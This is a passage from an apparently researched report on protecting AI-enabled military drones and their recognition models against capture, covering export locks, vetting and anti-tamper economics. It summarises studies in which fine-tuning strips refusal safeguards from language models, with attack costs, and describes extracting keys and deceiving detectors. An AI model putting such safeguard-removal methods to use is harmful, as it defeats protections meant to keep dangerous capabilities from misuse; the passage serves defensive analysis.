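Ordinary retraining on harmless examples also weakened the models' refusals. A buyer who adapts a drone to desert landscapes might therefore weaken a trained lock by accident. However, Hossain and colleagues studied refusals, and a detector trained not to report tanks may behave differently. There appears to be no public test of a trained lock on a drone's detector, so a seller should pay an outside team to attack such a lock before relying on it. Even leading AI companies seldom report such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only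 leading openly published model known to have undergone hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

### Training without the knowledge

The evidence for omission is better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out biology texts that might help somebody make a weapon. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training collection. In another version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The models lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

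The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, but after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, the models still did much worse than an unfiltered model. Earlier defences, which tried to suppress knowledge after training, generally failed within a few hundred steps. One of them also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

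The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics chips, which would cost a captor about $100 if the chips rented for $3 an hour each. The experiment shows that leaving a subject out of a model works better than locking it, but a captor with a bigger budget might still be able to teach the model the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes a similar point about models that withstand thousands of training steps, since attacks of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

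Omission also failed to stop a filtered model from using the answer when the researchers supplied it in a passage. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's processing of the forbidden subject prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. A drone has a similar weakness if its software accepts a reference picture of the target, as the Lancet's does. Even if the drone's detector was never trained on tanks, a tracker that matches the camera image to a photograph can still follow one.

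The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods about the subject, but this did not help and often raised its score on the tests. They suspect that the false documents still familiarised it with the topic. A drone maker that trains its export detector to call tanks "trees" should expect the same problem, because the training would show the detector thousands of tanks.

Filtering the training data takes less compute for a drone's detector than for a language model, because the detector is hundreds of times smaller. But leaving out people and lorries would mean training a detector from scratch, and it would achieve little because public detectors already recognise both.

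### Targets, lost links, swarms and borders

The value of omission therefore depends on how easily a captor can replace the missing function.

| Function | A lock might be | Omission would mean | How easily a captor could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | A list of permitted targets | A model trained without the others | Easily for people and lorries, less easily for particular military vehicles |
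| Attack without a live link | A rule to break off when the link drops | No tracking software, or no onboard computer | Easily for basic tracking |
| Swarm coordination | A maximum group size | No coordination code | With more difficulty, since it needs several compatible drones |
| Geographic limits | A map of forbidden areas | No terrain images for other regions | Easily where good satellite images are on sale |

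Removing the ability to attack without a live link from export versions might help keep a human in charge, but this ability is no longer rare. Hambling reports that manufacturers add it to first-person-view attack drones for a few hundred dollars. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, pilots steered the drones through the Russian mobile phone network, and backup AI targeting sometimes completed the final approach. Buyers facing heavy jamming will want this ability, so an export version without it may lose the sale to a competitor.

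The seller could instead put the tracking software on the ground station, so that a captured drone contains none of it. Tracking would then work only while the drone is connected to the station, but it is most useful when that connection is lost.

Swarm coordination is better suited to a lock with keys, because the drones have to exchange messages. If each drone needs its own key to join a group, the owner can set the other drones to ignore a missing one, and a captor can't use it to join the owner's swarm. The captor can still copy the coordination code, give its own drones new keys and use them as a separate swarm. A maximum group size gives even less protection, since a captor with root access can raise the limit from 4 to 40. The DronDoc developers were writing swarm software of their own, though they apparently never flew it.

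Geographic limits are unusual because they take away permission instead of ability. A drone with a working satellite receiver can find its way anywhere, and the limit is only a rule that it must check its position against a map and stop if it is outside the permitted area. A captor can replace the map, feed the drone a false position or delete the rule. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored photographs can come closer to lacking the ability. If the seller supplies photographs of only one region, the drone cannot navigate this way elsewhere. A captor who understands the file format can add photographs of other regions, but this takes longer than deleting a boundary from a map. The drone must also have no satellite receiver, or the captor can use that instead.

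### When the seller holds the key

Buyers object that a lock the seller controls makes them dependent on the seller. In early 2025 this became a public dispute over the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that about twenty countries are buying or helping to build. Rumours spread that the United States could remotely disable exported F-35s with a "kill switch". Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies were publicly reconsidering their future fighter purchases amid tensions with Washington.

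On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch," and said that established agreements gave all operators what they needed to maintain and fly the aircraft. *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, an article on the website of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, calls the idea a rumour that seemingly began on social media without evidence. There is no public evidence of a remote off-switch, but a buyer without access to the aircraft's full software cannot rule one out.

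The denial did not settle the larger complaint about buyers' dependence on the seller. The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* points out that Lockheed Martin, and to a lesser extent the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, kept key data rights, and that the supply chain was still centred on the United States. A seller can ground a fleet without a secret switch by no longer sending spare parts and updates, though this takes longer.

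Expiring authorisations would make this dependence explicit. Suppose a country has 500 drones, each with a 30-day authorisation, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the seller stops renewing, about 17 drones lose their locked functions each day, and the whole fleet has lost them after 30 days. The seller may have good reasons to stop, such as the buyer bombing a city. But the buyer also has to plan for a new government in the seller's country, and for an enemy who blocks the renewals. A remote command that disables drones immediately would be even more dangerous, because an enemy who learned to send it could disable the whole fleet.

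Sellers can answer that the realistic alternative to a locked weapon is sometimes no weapon. American officials presented the HIMARS alteration as a way to limit the risk of escalation while continuing to arm Ukraine, and the launchers had a major effect on the battlefield even with the shorter-range rockets. The argument is much weaker when the alteration is secret than when the buyer knows about it before signing. The buyer may discover a secret alteration in the middle of a battle, and the secrecy makes the seller's later denials harder to believe, even when they are true.

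Part of the conflict disappears if the buyer controls the authorisations. The seller can deliver drones whose functions need an authorisation, along with the equipment to issue it. A captured drone still stops working when its authorisation runs out, and no foreign government can withhold the renewal. However, the seller can no longer control how the buyer uses the drone. If it fears misuse of a particular function, it can leave that function out and tell the buyer. The buyer then gets a less capable but predictable drone. For the functions it does deliver, the seller has to rely on the conditions of the export licence and its judgement of the buyer.

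## Vetting buyers and checking what they do with the drones

Once a drone has been sold abroad, the buyer decides where it flies, who guards it and who else sees it. Governments try to influence this through end-user vetting, which means checking before a sale who will use a product, for what, and whether they may pass it on. After delivery, they can check where the product is and how the buyer uses it, which is called end-use monitoring. The American system is the best documented, because US auditors have published figures on how it worked in a war.

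### One sale from request to use

Suppose a friendly government wants 200 small reconnaissance drones that recognise vehicles by camera, and an American company makes them. If the drones are military equipment, the buyer can ask the American government to procure them, which is called a Foreign Military Sale. The State Department decides whether to allow the sale, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, part of the Pentagon, runs it. The buyer can instead contract directly with the company, which must then apply to the State Department for an export licence. The Commerce Department handles exports of civil drones, products with both civil and military uses, and some less sensitive military products.

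Officials screen everyone involved, including shipping agents, against lists of people and companies barred from receiving such goods. In a direct sale, the State Department can also order a check under Blue Lantern, its programme for verifying commercial arms exports. Embassy staff typically check whether the buyer exists, placed the order and has a plausible use for it. These checks can come before or after the department issues a licence, according to the Lead IG (2026), the inspector general who coordinates oversight of American aid to Ukraine.

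A buyer of sensitive military equipment sold directly must also sign an end-use certificate. The certificate names the product, the user and the purpose, and commits the buyer not to resell or re-export the product without American permission. The State Department can require the buyer's government to sign too. In a Foreign Military Sale, the agreement between the two governments contains the same commitments. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, explains that a buyer needs the State Department's written consent to transfer an item, dispose of it or change its use. The requirement covers technical data as well as hardware.

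After delivery, the Pentagon monitors government-to-government sales through a programme called Golden Sentry, while the State Department uses Blue Lantern for direct sales. Golden Sentry applies stricter checks, called enhanced monitoring, to items that contain sensitive technology or are at high risk of diversion to someone the seller did not approve. Embassy staff inspect the buyer's storage sites and count each item by serial number, normally within 90 days of delivery and then once a year. As of June 2026, 21 types of equipment required enhanced monitoring, including the Switchblade, a small American attack drone that the United States has supplied to Ukraine.

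The smaller Switchblade model costs about $78,000 and the larger one about $202,000, according to the DoD OIG. At those prices, it makes sense to pay someone to find and record every drone. Inspecting a $300 drone might cost more than the drone itself, so governments are unlikely to monitor the cheapest attritable drones one by one.

An American exporter who deliberately breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. A foreign government that breaks its promises can lose access to American weapons. In 1982, the United States stopped supplying cluster munitions to Israel for six years because of how Israel had used them in Lebanon. Such cutoffs are rare because they also damage an alliance, so a buyer may expect to avoid one.

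| Step | Sale through the US government | Military drone sold directly | Civil or dual-use drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | State approves, the Pentagon runs the sale | State issues a licence | Commerce issues a licence, if the drone needs one |
| Check on the buyer | State and the embassy | State, through Blue Lantern | The company, and Commerce if there is a licence |
| Promise on use and re-export | Agreement between governments | End-use certificate | Licence conditions, or a certificate the company asks for |
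| Inspection after delivery | The Pentagon, through Golden Sentry | State, through Blue Lantern | Occasional checks by Commerce |
| Penalty for a breach | State can stop further sales | Fines, prison, loss of licences | Fines, prison, loss of export rights |

### Swiss inspections

European governments have traditionally put most of their effort into deciding whether to approve arms sales. Switzerland began inspecting weapons after delivery because Swiss-made hand grenades turned up in Syria in 2012. Swiss investigators found that Switzerland had sold the grenades to the United Arab Emirates years earlier, and that the Emirates had given some to Jordan, from where they reached Syria.

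Foreign governments that buy Swiss arms sign a declaration that they will not re-export them. Since the grenade case, the Swiss government has been able to reserve the right to inspect the goods. Officials from its economic affairs secretariat, which also licenses arms exports, visit the buyer and compare the weapons in its stores with the delivery records. Germany carried out its first such inspection in 2017, starting with small arms.

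A re-export ban works best on buyers that respect the law, and those may not be the buyers the seller is worried about. In 2022 Germany wanted to give Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for its Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles. Switzerland refused permission, and Germany complied. By contrast, the government that passed grenades to Jordan did so without asking permission.

### What auditors found in Ukraine

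Golden Sentry was hardest to carry out in Ukraine. The American embassy in Kyiv closed when Russia invaded in February 2022, and thousands of sensitive items arrived before American staff could count any of them. Staff began counting some items in transit in July and resumed limited inventories inside Ukraine by October. In December the Pentagon changed its rules to let Ukrainian forces count the items with bar-code scanners and report the results.

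The first audit, released in January 2024, covered about $1.7 billion of equipment under enhanced monitoring. It found that $1 billion of that equipment had not been properly scanned and entered in the database within 90 days, Federal Times (2024) reported. An overdue inventory means that nobody has confirmed where an item is, not necessarily that it is missing.

The records had improved a great deal by the follow-up audit. Between June 2023 and May 2024 the value of monitored equipment rose to $2.61 billion, but the overdue share fell from 60 per cent to 12 per cent, or from $1 billion to $200 million. DoD OIG credits much of this to quarterly reports from the Ukrainian armed forces. Two thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022. The auditors thought Ukrainian units had probably fired or lost many of these before anyone recorded use and losses by serial number,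 which is plausible but can no longer be checked.

Ukrainian units also mistakenly reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended that later turned out to be in their stores.

The worst records concerned weapons that another country had bought from the United States and then given to Ukraine. American officials had to consent to each such transfer, but nobody was responsible for telling the embassy staff who kept the count. The auditors sampled 175 of these items:

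- 52 had no inventory data at all
- 50 were in the database only because someone had added them after they arrived
- 54 had received an initial count in Poland or Ukraine
- of the 50 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the sample, one had received an initial count

In a comparison sample of items that came straight from American stocks or manufacturers, staff had entered 97 per cent in the database within 45 days. At least one batch of missiles listed under Ukraine may never have left the donor country. So the American government could approve a re-export and still not know whether it had happened.

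Later reports are somewhat more reassuring. The Lead IG's report for April to June 2026 relays a statement by US European Command that the Pentagon has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of American weapons in Ukraine. The finding carries some weight after four years and a lot of scrutiny, but it depends heavily on reports from Ukrainian units and on a database with known gaps. The State Department's law enforcement bureau, which equips Ukrainian police and border guards, cannot send its staff near the front. It has had no outside contractor to monitor on its behalf since March 2023, though it is now looking for one.

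As in Ukraine, the United States struggled to keep track of sensitive weapons in Israel during the first year of Israel's war with Hamas, according to a Jerusalem Post report on an audit completed in December 2025. Monitoring seems to be weakest during a war, which is also when drones get captured.

### Software in an inventory of serial numbers

Golden Sentry was designed to track physical objects. An inspector who visits the buyer of the 200 reconnaissance drones can scan all 200 serial numbers, but the scan cannot detect whether a technician has copied the recognition model from one drone and sold it. The law treats selling the copied model as seriously as selling a drone.

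An inspector could also hash the files on each drone and compare the results with the seller's to check whether the drone runs the approved software. This detects tampering, such as a buyer removing a restriction, but not copying, which leaves the original files unchanged. Encrypting the model under a device key is more useful against copying, but only until the buyer extracts the key.

The seller could also mark each buyer's model, for example by training it to give an odd answer to a few secret images that differ for each buyer. If a copy then turned up in somebody else's drone, the seller could show it the images and find out which buyer had leaked it. The mark only helps if someone finds the copy, and retraining may remove the mark. But a government that risks being named might guard the files more carefully.

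Software updates cause another difficulty. Officials approve the product as it exists on the day of the licence, but a year later the manufacturer may send an update that turns a drone that follows a target into one that chooses targets, with no new hardware. American law treats sending controlled software abroad as an export, so the new version may need its own licence. This control depends on the company recognising that the update has changed the product enough to need a new licence, and applying for one.

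Updates also give the seller some power over the buyer after delivery. Hardware keeps working if the buyer refuses an inspection, but old software loses much of its value in a war where drones change every few months. The seller can withhold the next model update until the buyer has accounted for its drones. As with expiring authorisations, the buyer may resent depending on the seller.

Some companies sell AI guidance kits or autonomy software without the aircraft. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Auterion, a drone software company, to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukrainian drones. A manufacturer may buy a kit or a software licence, build it into its own drone and sell the drone to a third country. The original seller then learns little from the manufacturer's end-use certificate about who will fly the drone. It has to require a certificate from the final user too, or forbid the manufacturer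 from selling the drone without its approval.

Joint production spreads the software further. By mid-2026 Ukraine had signed agreements on drones or counter-drone systems with 18 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to figures the Lead IG obtained from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agreements with those three Gulf states also provide for Ukrainian weapon exports. Few companies have tested autonomy in battle as much as Ukrainian ones, so Ukraine's export office will increasingly decide who gets battle-tested software. The United States has been helping that office with an online licensing system and helping Ukrainian customs with a database of more than 6,200 risky companies and people.

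### What suppliers say about their customers

Helsing, a German company that makes attack drones and military AI, says it sells only to democracies. Palmer Luckey of Anduril has argued that elected governments should decide which countries get weapons, and that companies should not make foreign policy. Helsing promises more restraint than the law requires. Under Luckey's approach, a company's vetting is about as good as its government's. The phrase "only democracies" leaves a lot open, since governments change and a democracy can resell what it buys. Such policies would be easier to judge if suppliers published their criteria and how many customers they had refused, but no such record appears to exist.

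DJI, which makes the Mavic, says its drones are for civilian use and requires distributors to agree not to sell them to customers who clearly plan military use. In April 2022 it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, but soldiers on both sides went on flying Mavics in large numbers because resellers in other countries kept supplying them. A company that sells through shops cannot vet the final user of every drone, and the makers of commercial computers like those in Russian drones have the same problem. Online services are little better at vetting users, as the DronDoc developers' access to Claude showed.

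### A part that passed through a front company

One criminal case illustrates how a buyer can defeat screening. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Investigators traced the navigation system in the wreckage to an Iranian company. In December 2024 US prosecutors charged the company's founder and an employee of an American chip manufacturer with conspiring to get US technology to Iran, partly through a firm in Switzerland.

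The indictment gives only the prosecutors' side, but the method it describes is common and hard to detect. A clerk who checks the customer's name against a list of sanctioned companies will find nothing if the customer is a new Swiss firm with an ordinary business. The clerk would need to ask who owns the firm, what it makes and why it needs these parts. An insider at the manufacturer can make the answers look better than they are.

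The case also shows that captured drones help to enforce export rules. Investigators found the finished product in the wreckage, so they could detect the diversion without finding parts missing from an inventory.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States changed its rules three times in the year to August 2026. Overall, buying an American drone has become easier, though some checks have become stricter.

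The first change, in September 2025, was a new US interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries. The regime restricts exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, because they could deliver nuclear weapons. Members are supposed to refuse such sales in nearly all cases, though the first Trump administration had already exempted some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour in 2020. Under the new interpretation, the State Department reviews requests for large drones case by case, much as it does for fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

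This makes it easier to approve sales but does not change monitoring after delivery. Reuters (2025) reported that it opens the way for sales to the United Arab Emirates and eastern Europe, and for more than 100 MQ-9s that Saudi Arabia had requested. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank that favoured the change, pointed out that it was still unclear whether it would come with principles for deciding which drones could go to which buyers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* notes that Washington had previously kept large drones from Kyiv for fear that the enemy would get hold of the technology. The same worry applies to Saudi Arabia, which borders Yemen, where the Iranian-backed Houthis have shot down a number of American MQ-9s.

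The second change was President Trump's executive order of 6 February 2026, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to set clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. It also told the State, War and Commerce departments to form a joint group on end-use monitoring, partly to reduce the risk of diversion. It gave the State Department 60 days to plan how to reduce the "onerous" process for approving third-party transfers, with "due consideration to technology security risks".

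The order probably loosens checks where the auditors had found the worst records, although clear criteria and a joint group could improve monitoring. *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), the White House's official summary, presents the changes to monitoring and third-party transfers as a way to cut delays and bureaucracy. The Stimson Center, a think tank, reads the instructions as mostly implying less regulation. The auditors had asked for more communication about third-party transfers, and an easier process could still satisfy them if it required the departments to tell the embassies what they had approved.

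The third change concerned civil drones. In January, an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, let companies send drones that fly for less than an hour to most members of an international export-control group without a licence. Under the final rule, which took effect on 13 August, national security controls begin at a flight time of three hours (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The old limit was one hour, or 30 minutes for drones that could fly in strong winds. The bureau also removed these controls from the software and technology for the shorter-range drones. According to the law firm Steptoe, the bureau wanted the rules to reflect what buyers can already get elsewhere.

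Almost no battery-powered quadcopter can fly for three hours, so companies can now send most of them to most countries without a licence. The exceptions are drones designed for military use and those with certain advanced cameras, lasers, radars or motion sensors, according to WSGR, another law firm. The firm does not mention recognition software among the exceptions, so a civil drone that finds and follows vehicles may also be exportable without a licence, provided nobody has adapted it for an army.

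Parts of the rule are stricter for military buyers. Some previously unlisted drones are now listed, and a company selling them to China, Venezuela or four other countries must make sure that no military user is involved. The bureau also confirmed that a drone with even one feature added for a military customer may count as a military item. But some military drones can now be exported under a licence exception if the bureau has first approved the type.

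The rule moves the work of screening buyers from the government to the seller, because without a licence application no official looks at the buyer in advance. WSGR advises companies that it may now be wise to ask for end-use certificates in many situations. A start-up with its first foreign order may not have the lawyers that a large manufacturer has for this work.

### What vetting can do about capture

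None of these checks can stop an enemy from picking up a drone that has come down in its territory. American officials do not count this as a monitoring failure. The Lead IG explains that battlefield capture is not illicit diversion, although Ukraine reports known and suspected captures. A buyer can therefore have a perfect record on diversion even if the enemy has captured many of its drones.

Vetting can limit the number of places from which the same software can be lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that four careful countries fly drones with the same model, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing a drone intact enough to copy. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If the manufacturer adds a fifth buyer that is fighting a war and leaves drones in unlocked sheds, with a 50 per cent chance of such a loss, the combined chance rises to about 67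 per cent. One poor buyer can therefore add more risk than several good ones, and the four careful countries may never hear that the sale has put their model at risk.

Rather than refuse the fifth buyer, the seller can offer it an export version without the most sensitive functions, or one whose AI model was trained separately, so that a copy reveals less about the other four buyers' drones. It can require secure storage, because a drone stolen from a depot is undamaged and may come with its manuals and ground station. It can also deliver in small batches, so that the buyer has fewer drones in stock at any time. These conditions matter most before fighting starts, because an army in combat will keep its drones wherever it can launch them.

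Prompt loss reports would also help, because an owner who knows the enemy has a particular drone can revoke its keys and start retraining the model. Under Golden Sentry, American staff are supposed to report losses immediately, but an earlier Pentagon audit found that reports from Ukraine were often late or incomplete. The loss categories are also too broad. A Ukrainian inventory from early 2024 lists the smaller Switchblades no longer in stock only as "expended in combat", which presumably includes any that hit the ground without exploding, the ones a captor would want. Reports on drones with AI on board could also include whether the warhead went off, where the drone came down and which software version it carried.

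## How much time protection buys and what it costs

A well-equipped captor with enough drones will probably defeat any protection eventually, so an owner has to decide how much delay is worth paying for. The best-documented method for deciding this comes from the American anti-tamper programme.

### How the American programme chooses

*The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) explains anti-tamper techniques to managers of weapons programmes. It opens with an invented incident in which an engine failure brings down an uncrewed aircraft deep in enemy territory and one of its air-to-air missiles survives undamaged. The missile beats enemy jamming only because of algorithms in its processor, so an enemy who reads them can soon adjust its jammers to defeat every missile of that type.

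The method has ten steps. The manufacturer and government engineers usually carry out the first six, which estimate what would happen without any protection:

1. List the technologies whose loss would matter.
2. Work out who would want them, and whether to defeat them, improve on them or pass them on.
3. Find the weak points.
4. Describe how an attack would proceed.
5. Estimate the damage, including the cost of regaining the lost advantage.
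6. Estimate how long the attack would take, and how soon the technology will be out of date anyway.

In the other four steps, the engineers collect possible protections, discard the obviously poor ones, compare the rest and choose a combination. They weigh how long each protection would delay an attacker against its price and its effect on the schedule, performance, reliability and safety.

The sixth step can show that protection is pointless. A special-purpose chip may be critical when engineers design it into a weapon, but heavy spending to protect it makes little sense if commercial chips will match it within three to five years. In another example from Huber and Scott, $10 million buys five years of protection for a weapon that costs $50 million to develop, and a manager may reasonably refuse to add 20 per cent to the development cost. The same $10 million is much easier to justify if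 it buys ten years for a larger programme.

Encryption can sometimes give an owner a long delay for little extra effort. A 1997 estimate put the time needed to break a 40-bit key at two seconds, a 56-bit key at 35 hours, and a 128-bit key at 10¹⁹ years. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. But a captor who can glitch the chip into revealing its key doesn't have to try them all, so the owner should plan around how long the chip resists.

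### Hainan and the current rules

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3, a crewed aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. Before the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing there, the crew reportedly attacked computers and hard drives with hammers and poured coffee into them. China held the crew for ten days, took the aircraft apart and returned it in crates. American Navy officials believe China learned valuable things from it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-tamper technologies seek to keep critical military systems data* (2010).

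The Pentagon issued anti-tamper memos in February 1999 and January 2001, before the Hainan incident. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) lists both among the documents it replaced. The magazine is therefore wrong that the first such memos began circulating within months of the incident, though Hainan probably made the policy more urgent. In 2003 the Pentagon set up an office to develop anti-tamper technology.

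That 2015 directive now governs the programme, together with the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015). Both were last amended in 2020 and still appeared in late summer 2026 in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, and its companion list of instructions. Programme managers look for critical program information, meaning the parts of a system that give American forces a technical advantage. They then rate three things:

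- **Consequence:** how much advantage the United States would lose, and how much time and money it would need to regain it.
- **Exposure:** how likely an adversary is to get hold of the equipment.
- **Threat:** how interested and how skilled that adversary is.

Higher combined risk requires stronger protection. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* tells managers to assume by default that a system's exposure is as high as an exported system's, which is realistic for an attritable drone.

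The guide also excludes several things a captor would want. Unmodified commercial products do not count as critical program information, so an ordinary Jetson would not qualify, though the owner's retrained weights might. Flight routes and target coordinates don't count either, because other security rules cover them. A manager who followed only the anti-tamper rules could therefore protect a drone's model well but leave its launch location readable.

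Under the 2015 instruction, programmes that use similar critical information must protect it to a consistent level. If the same recognition model runs on an expensive reconnaissance aircraft and a cheap attack drone, strong protection on the aircraft achieves little when a captor can read the model from the drone. The owner therefore has to protect both or put a less valuable model in the drone.

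The Air Force leads the anti-tamper programme for the whole Pentagon. Each service must use evaluators independent of the programme that built its protections to test them, and officials must confirm that a system meets the anti-tamper requirements before it goes abroad.

### What a captor gains in months

An owner can estimate a captor's gain in months, but has to calculate it differently for copying and for countering.

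A captor who copies the software saves the time it would have needed to build an equally good system alone:

gain from copying = B − (E + F),

where B is the time to build the system, E the time to extract the software from a captured drone and F the time to get it working in the captor's own drones.

A captor who wants to jam or deceive the drones gains only the time during which its countermeasure works:

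gain from countering = U − (E + R),

where U is the time until the owner changes the software and R the time the captor needs to develop a response and distribute it. If either result is below zero, the captor gains nothing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state would need 12 months to build the system on its own. It needs 1 month to extract the software, 3 to field a copy and 4 to field a countermeasure. Drones go down every day, so the state gets each new version almost as soon as the owner issues it.

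| What the owner does | Gain from copying | Gain from countering |
|---|---|---|
| Updates once a year | 8 months | 7 months |
| Updates once a year and makes extraction take 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Updates every three months, with no extra protection | 8 months | None |

Making extraction take five months longer reduces both the gain from countering the software and the gain from copying it by five months. Frequent updates eliminate the gain from countering, because the owner replaces the software before the countermeasure is ready. They leave the gain from copying unchanged, because the stolen version can still find lorries.

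However, an update helps only if it removes the weakness that the captor exploits. Suppose each update has a 60 per cent chance of defeating a given countermeasure. With annual updates, the captor can use the countermeasure for an average of 15 months, including against versions issued after the one it studied. With updates every three months, the average falls to about 1.2 months.

Captors also get faster. Once the TU Berlin team had found a working fault on the Tegra X2, it could repeat the attack in seconds. If extraction takes almost no time and the captor can produce a new camouflage pattern in a month, it can use each pattern for two months before the next quarterly update. Ukrainian specialists are not yet that fast. They told The Kyiv Independent that a countermeasure takes them four to six months.

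The time a group gains by copying stolen software depends mostly on how long it would take to build its own. An armed group might need four years to build a good target recogniser. If it could extract a stolen one in six months and field it in another six, the theft would save it three years, and five more months of delay would make little difference. But such a group may be unable to extract the software at all. Protection therefore works mainly by keeping extraction beyond the group's skills, and a sponsor with a laboratory can overcome that by doing the extraction for it.

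By contrast, a competent team can write a basic tracker in about four months. In the example, extracting and fielding a stolen one takes just as long, so a captor saves no time even if the software is unprotected.

### A hundred captured drones

These calculations assume that the captor extracts the software. If each captured drone has an independent 2 per cent chance of yielding it, ten drones give the captor an 18 per cent chance of getting it at least once, and a hundred give an 87 per cent chance. To keep the risk below 10 per cent over a hundred losses, the owner would have to cut the chance per drone to about 0.1 per cent.

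In practice, the chances are seldom independent, partly because captors learn from failure. Suppose a captor has a 2 per cent chance of success with the first drone, and each failure raises its chance with the next by half a percentage point. After twenty drones, the captor has about a 75 per cent chance of having succeeded, compared with 33 per cent if it learned nothing.

A flaw shared by every drone can make the risk lower than the simple formula suggests. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the design contains an exploitable mistake, and that the mistake would give a captor a 10 per cent chance of extracting the software from each drone. The average chance per drone is still 2 per cent. But over a hundred captures, the captor's chance of success is only about 20 per cent, because capturing more drones doesn't help if the mistake doesn't exist. The owner should therefore spend its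 money on finding design mistakes before delivery.

In the Military & Aerospace Electronics article, Jeff Hughes, who led the Pentagon's anti-tamper technology office, raised the question of whether to use one approach everywhere or a different one for each system. One approach costs less to develop and test, but a captor who defeats it on one type of drone knows how to defeat it on the others. With several approaches, defeating one is less likely to help a captor defeat another, but each gets less testing.

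Giving each drone its own key also limits what a captor gains from extracting one. If the whole fleet shares a key, a captor who extracts it can read the storage chip of any wreck, even one whose processor has burned, and decrypt every later update they intercept until the owner changes the key. With separate keys, the captor must attack a working chip from another captured drone that has already received the update, and must do this again for each new version. The owner has to keep a register of keys and encrypt each update separately for every drone, which is simple for 200 drones but hard for 100,000 that soldiers assemble in workshops.

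### Giving each drone a different model

Even with separate keys, all the drones normally carry the same model, so a captor who finds an image that deceives one copy can use it against the rest. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on image classifiers for ordinary devices such as phones. Several common defences gave little or no protection once the attacker had a copy of the model and knew how the defence worked. One of them, adversarial training, which trains the model on deceptive images so that it learns to resist them, stopped none of the attacks in the main comparison.

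Their own method, VeilNN, gives every device a slightly different model. It adds units whose effects cancel out, and splits, merges or inserts layers without changing the model's output. These changes make the original harder to reconstruct, but models that give the same answers would also make the same mistakes. VeilNN therefore also makes small, different changes to the weights in each copy, which shift the borders between the categories the model recognises.

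The researchers then designed deceptive images on one copy and tried them on the others. At the recommended strength, 49 per cent of the images failed, averaged over five ways of designing them. The altered models lost about 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on average. Training a new model for each device was the only other defence that worked well, and it did somewhat worse than VeilNN at every attack strength.

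An attacker who had the original model from which VeilNN made the variants succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for one who had a single device's variant. An owner who uses variants therefore has to guard the original especially carefully and keep it off the drones.

Suppose four drones with different variants approach a disguised tank, and the disguise has a 50 per cent chance of deceiving each one. If the outcomes were independent, at least one drone would recognise the tank about 94 per cent of the time. Four identical models seeing the same view would probably all miss it if one did. The real benefit of using variants would be smaller, because a disguise that deceives one variant is more likely to deceive the next. A captor with fifty drones could also search for a pattern that deceives all fifty variants. The study's main tests gave the attacker one device and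 used digitally altered pictures, so they are weak evidence of how variants would handle paint or netting seen through a moving camera.

Using many variants of a model doesn't reduce the gain from copying, because any one of them recognises tanks well enough to be worth stealing. It also makes testing harder, because an air force that has approved one model for combat would have to decide whether that approval also covers 10,000 slightly different ones.

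### What protection costs on a $300 drone

Secure boot and disk encryption are already built into many onboard computers, so they cost little beyond the labor of setting them up. Separate key chips, sealed cases and sensors add to the price of every drone. If they added a hypothetical $30 to a $300 drone, the budget for 2,200 drones would buy only 2,000. For scale, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. The same $30 would be negligible on a $202,000 Switchblade.

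Development costs can matter more. The $10 million in Huber and Scott's example comes to $100 a drone if the owner builds 100,000 and $10,000 a drone if it builds 1,000. They also report that adding protection after engineers have frozen the design is extremely expensive. Dan Tarantine, then an executive at White Electronic Designs, an American supplier of protected electronics for guided munitions, told Military & Aerospace Electronics that few companies can do this work because it requires a secure facility and staff with security clearances. He had an interest in making his field sound difficult, but a workshop that assembles attack drones has no secure facility or cleared staff.

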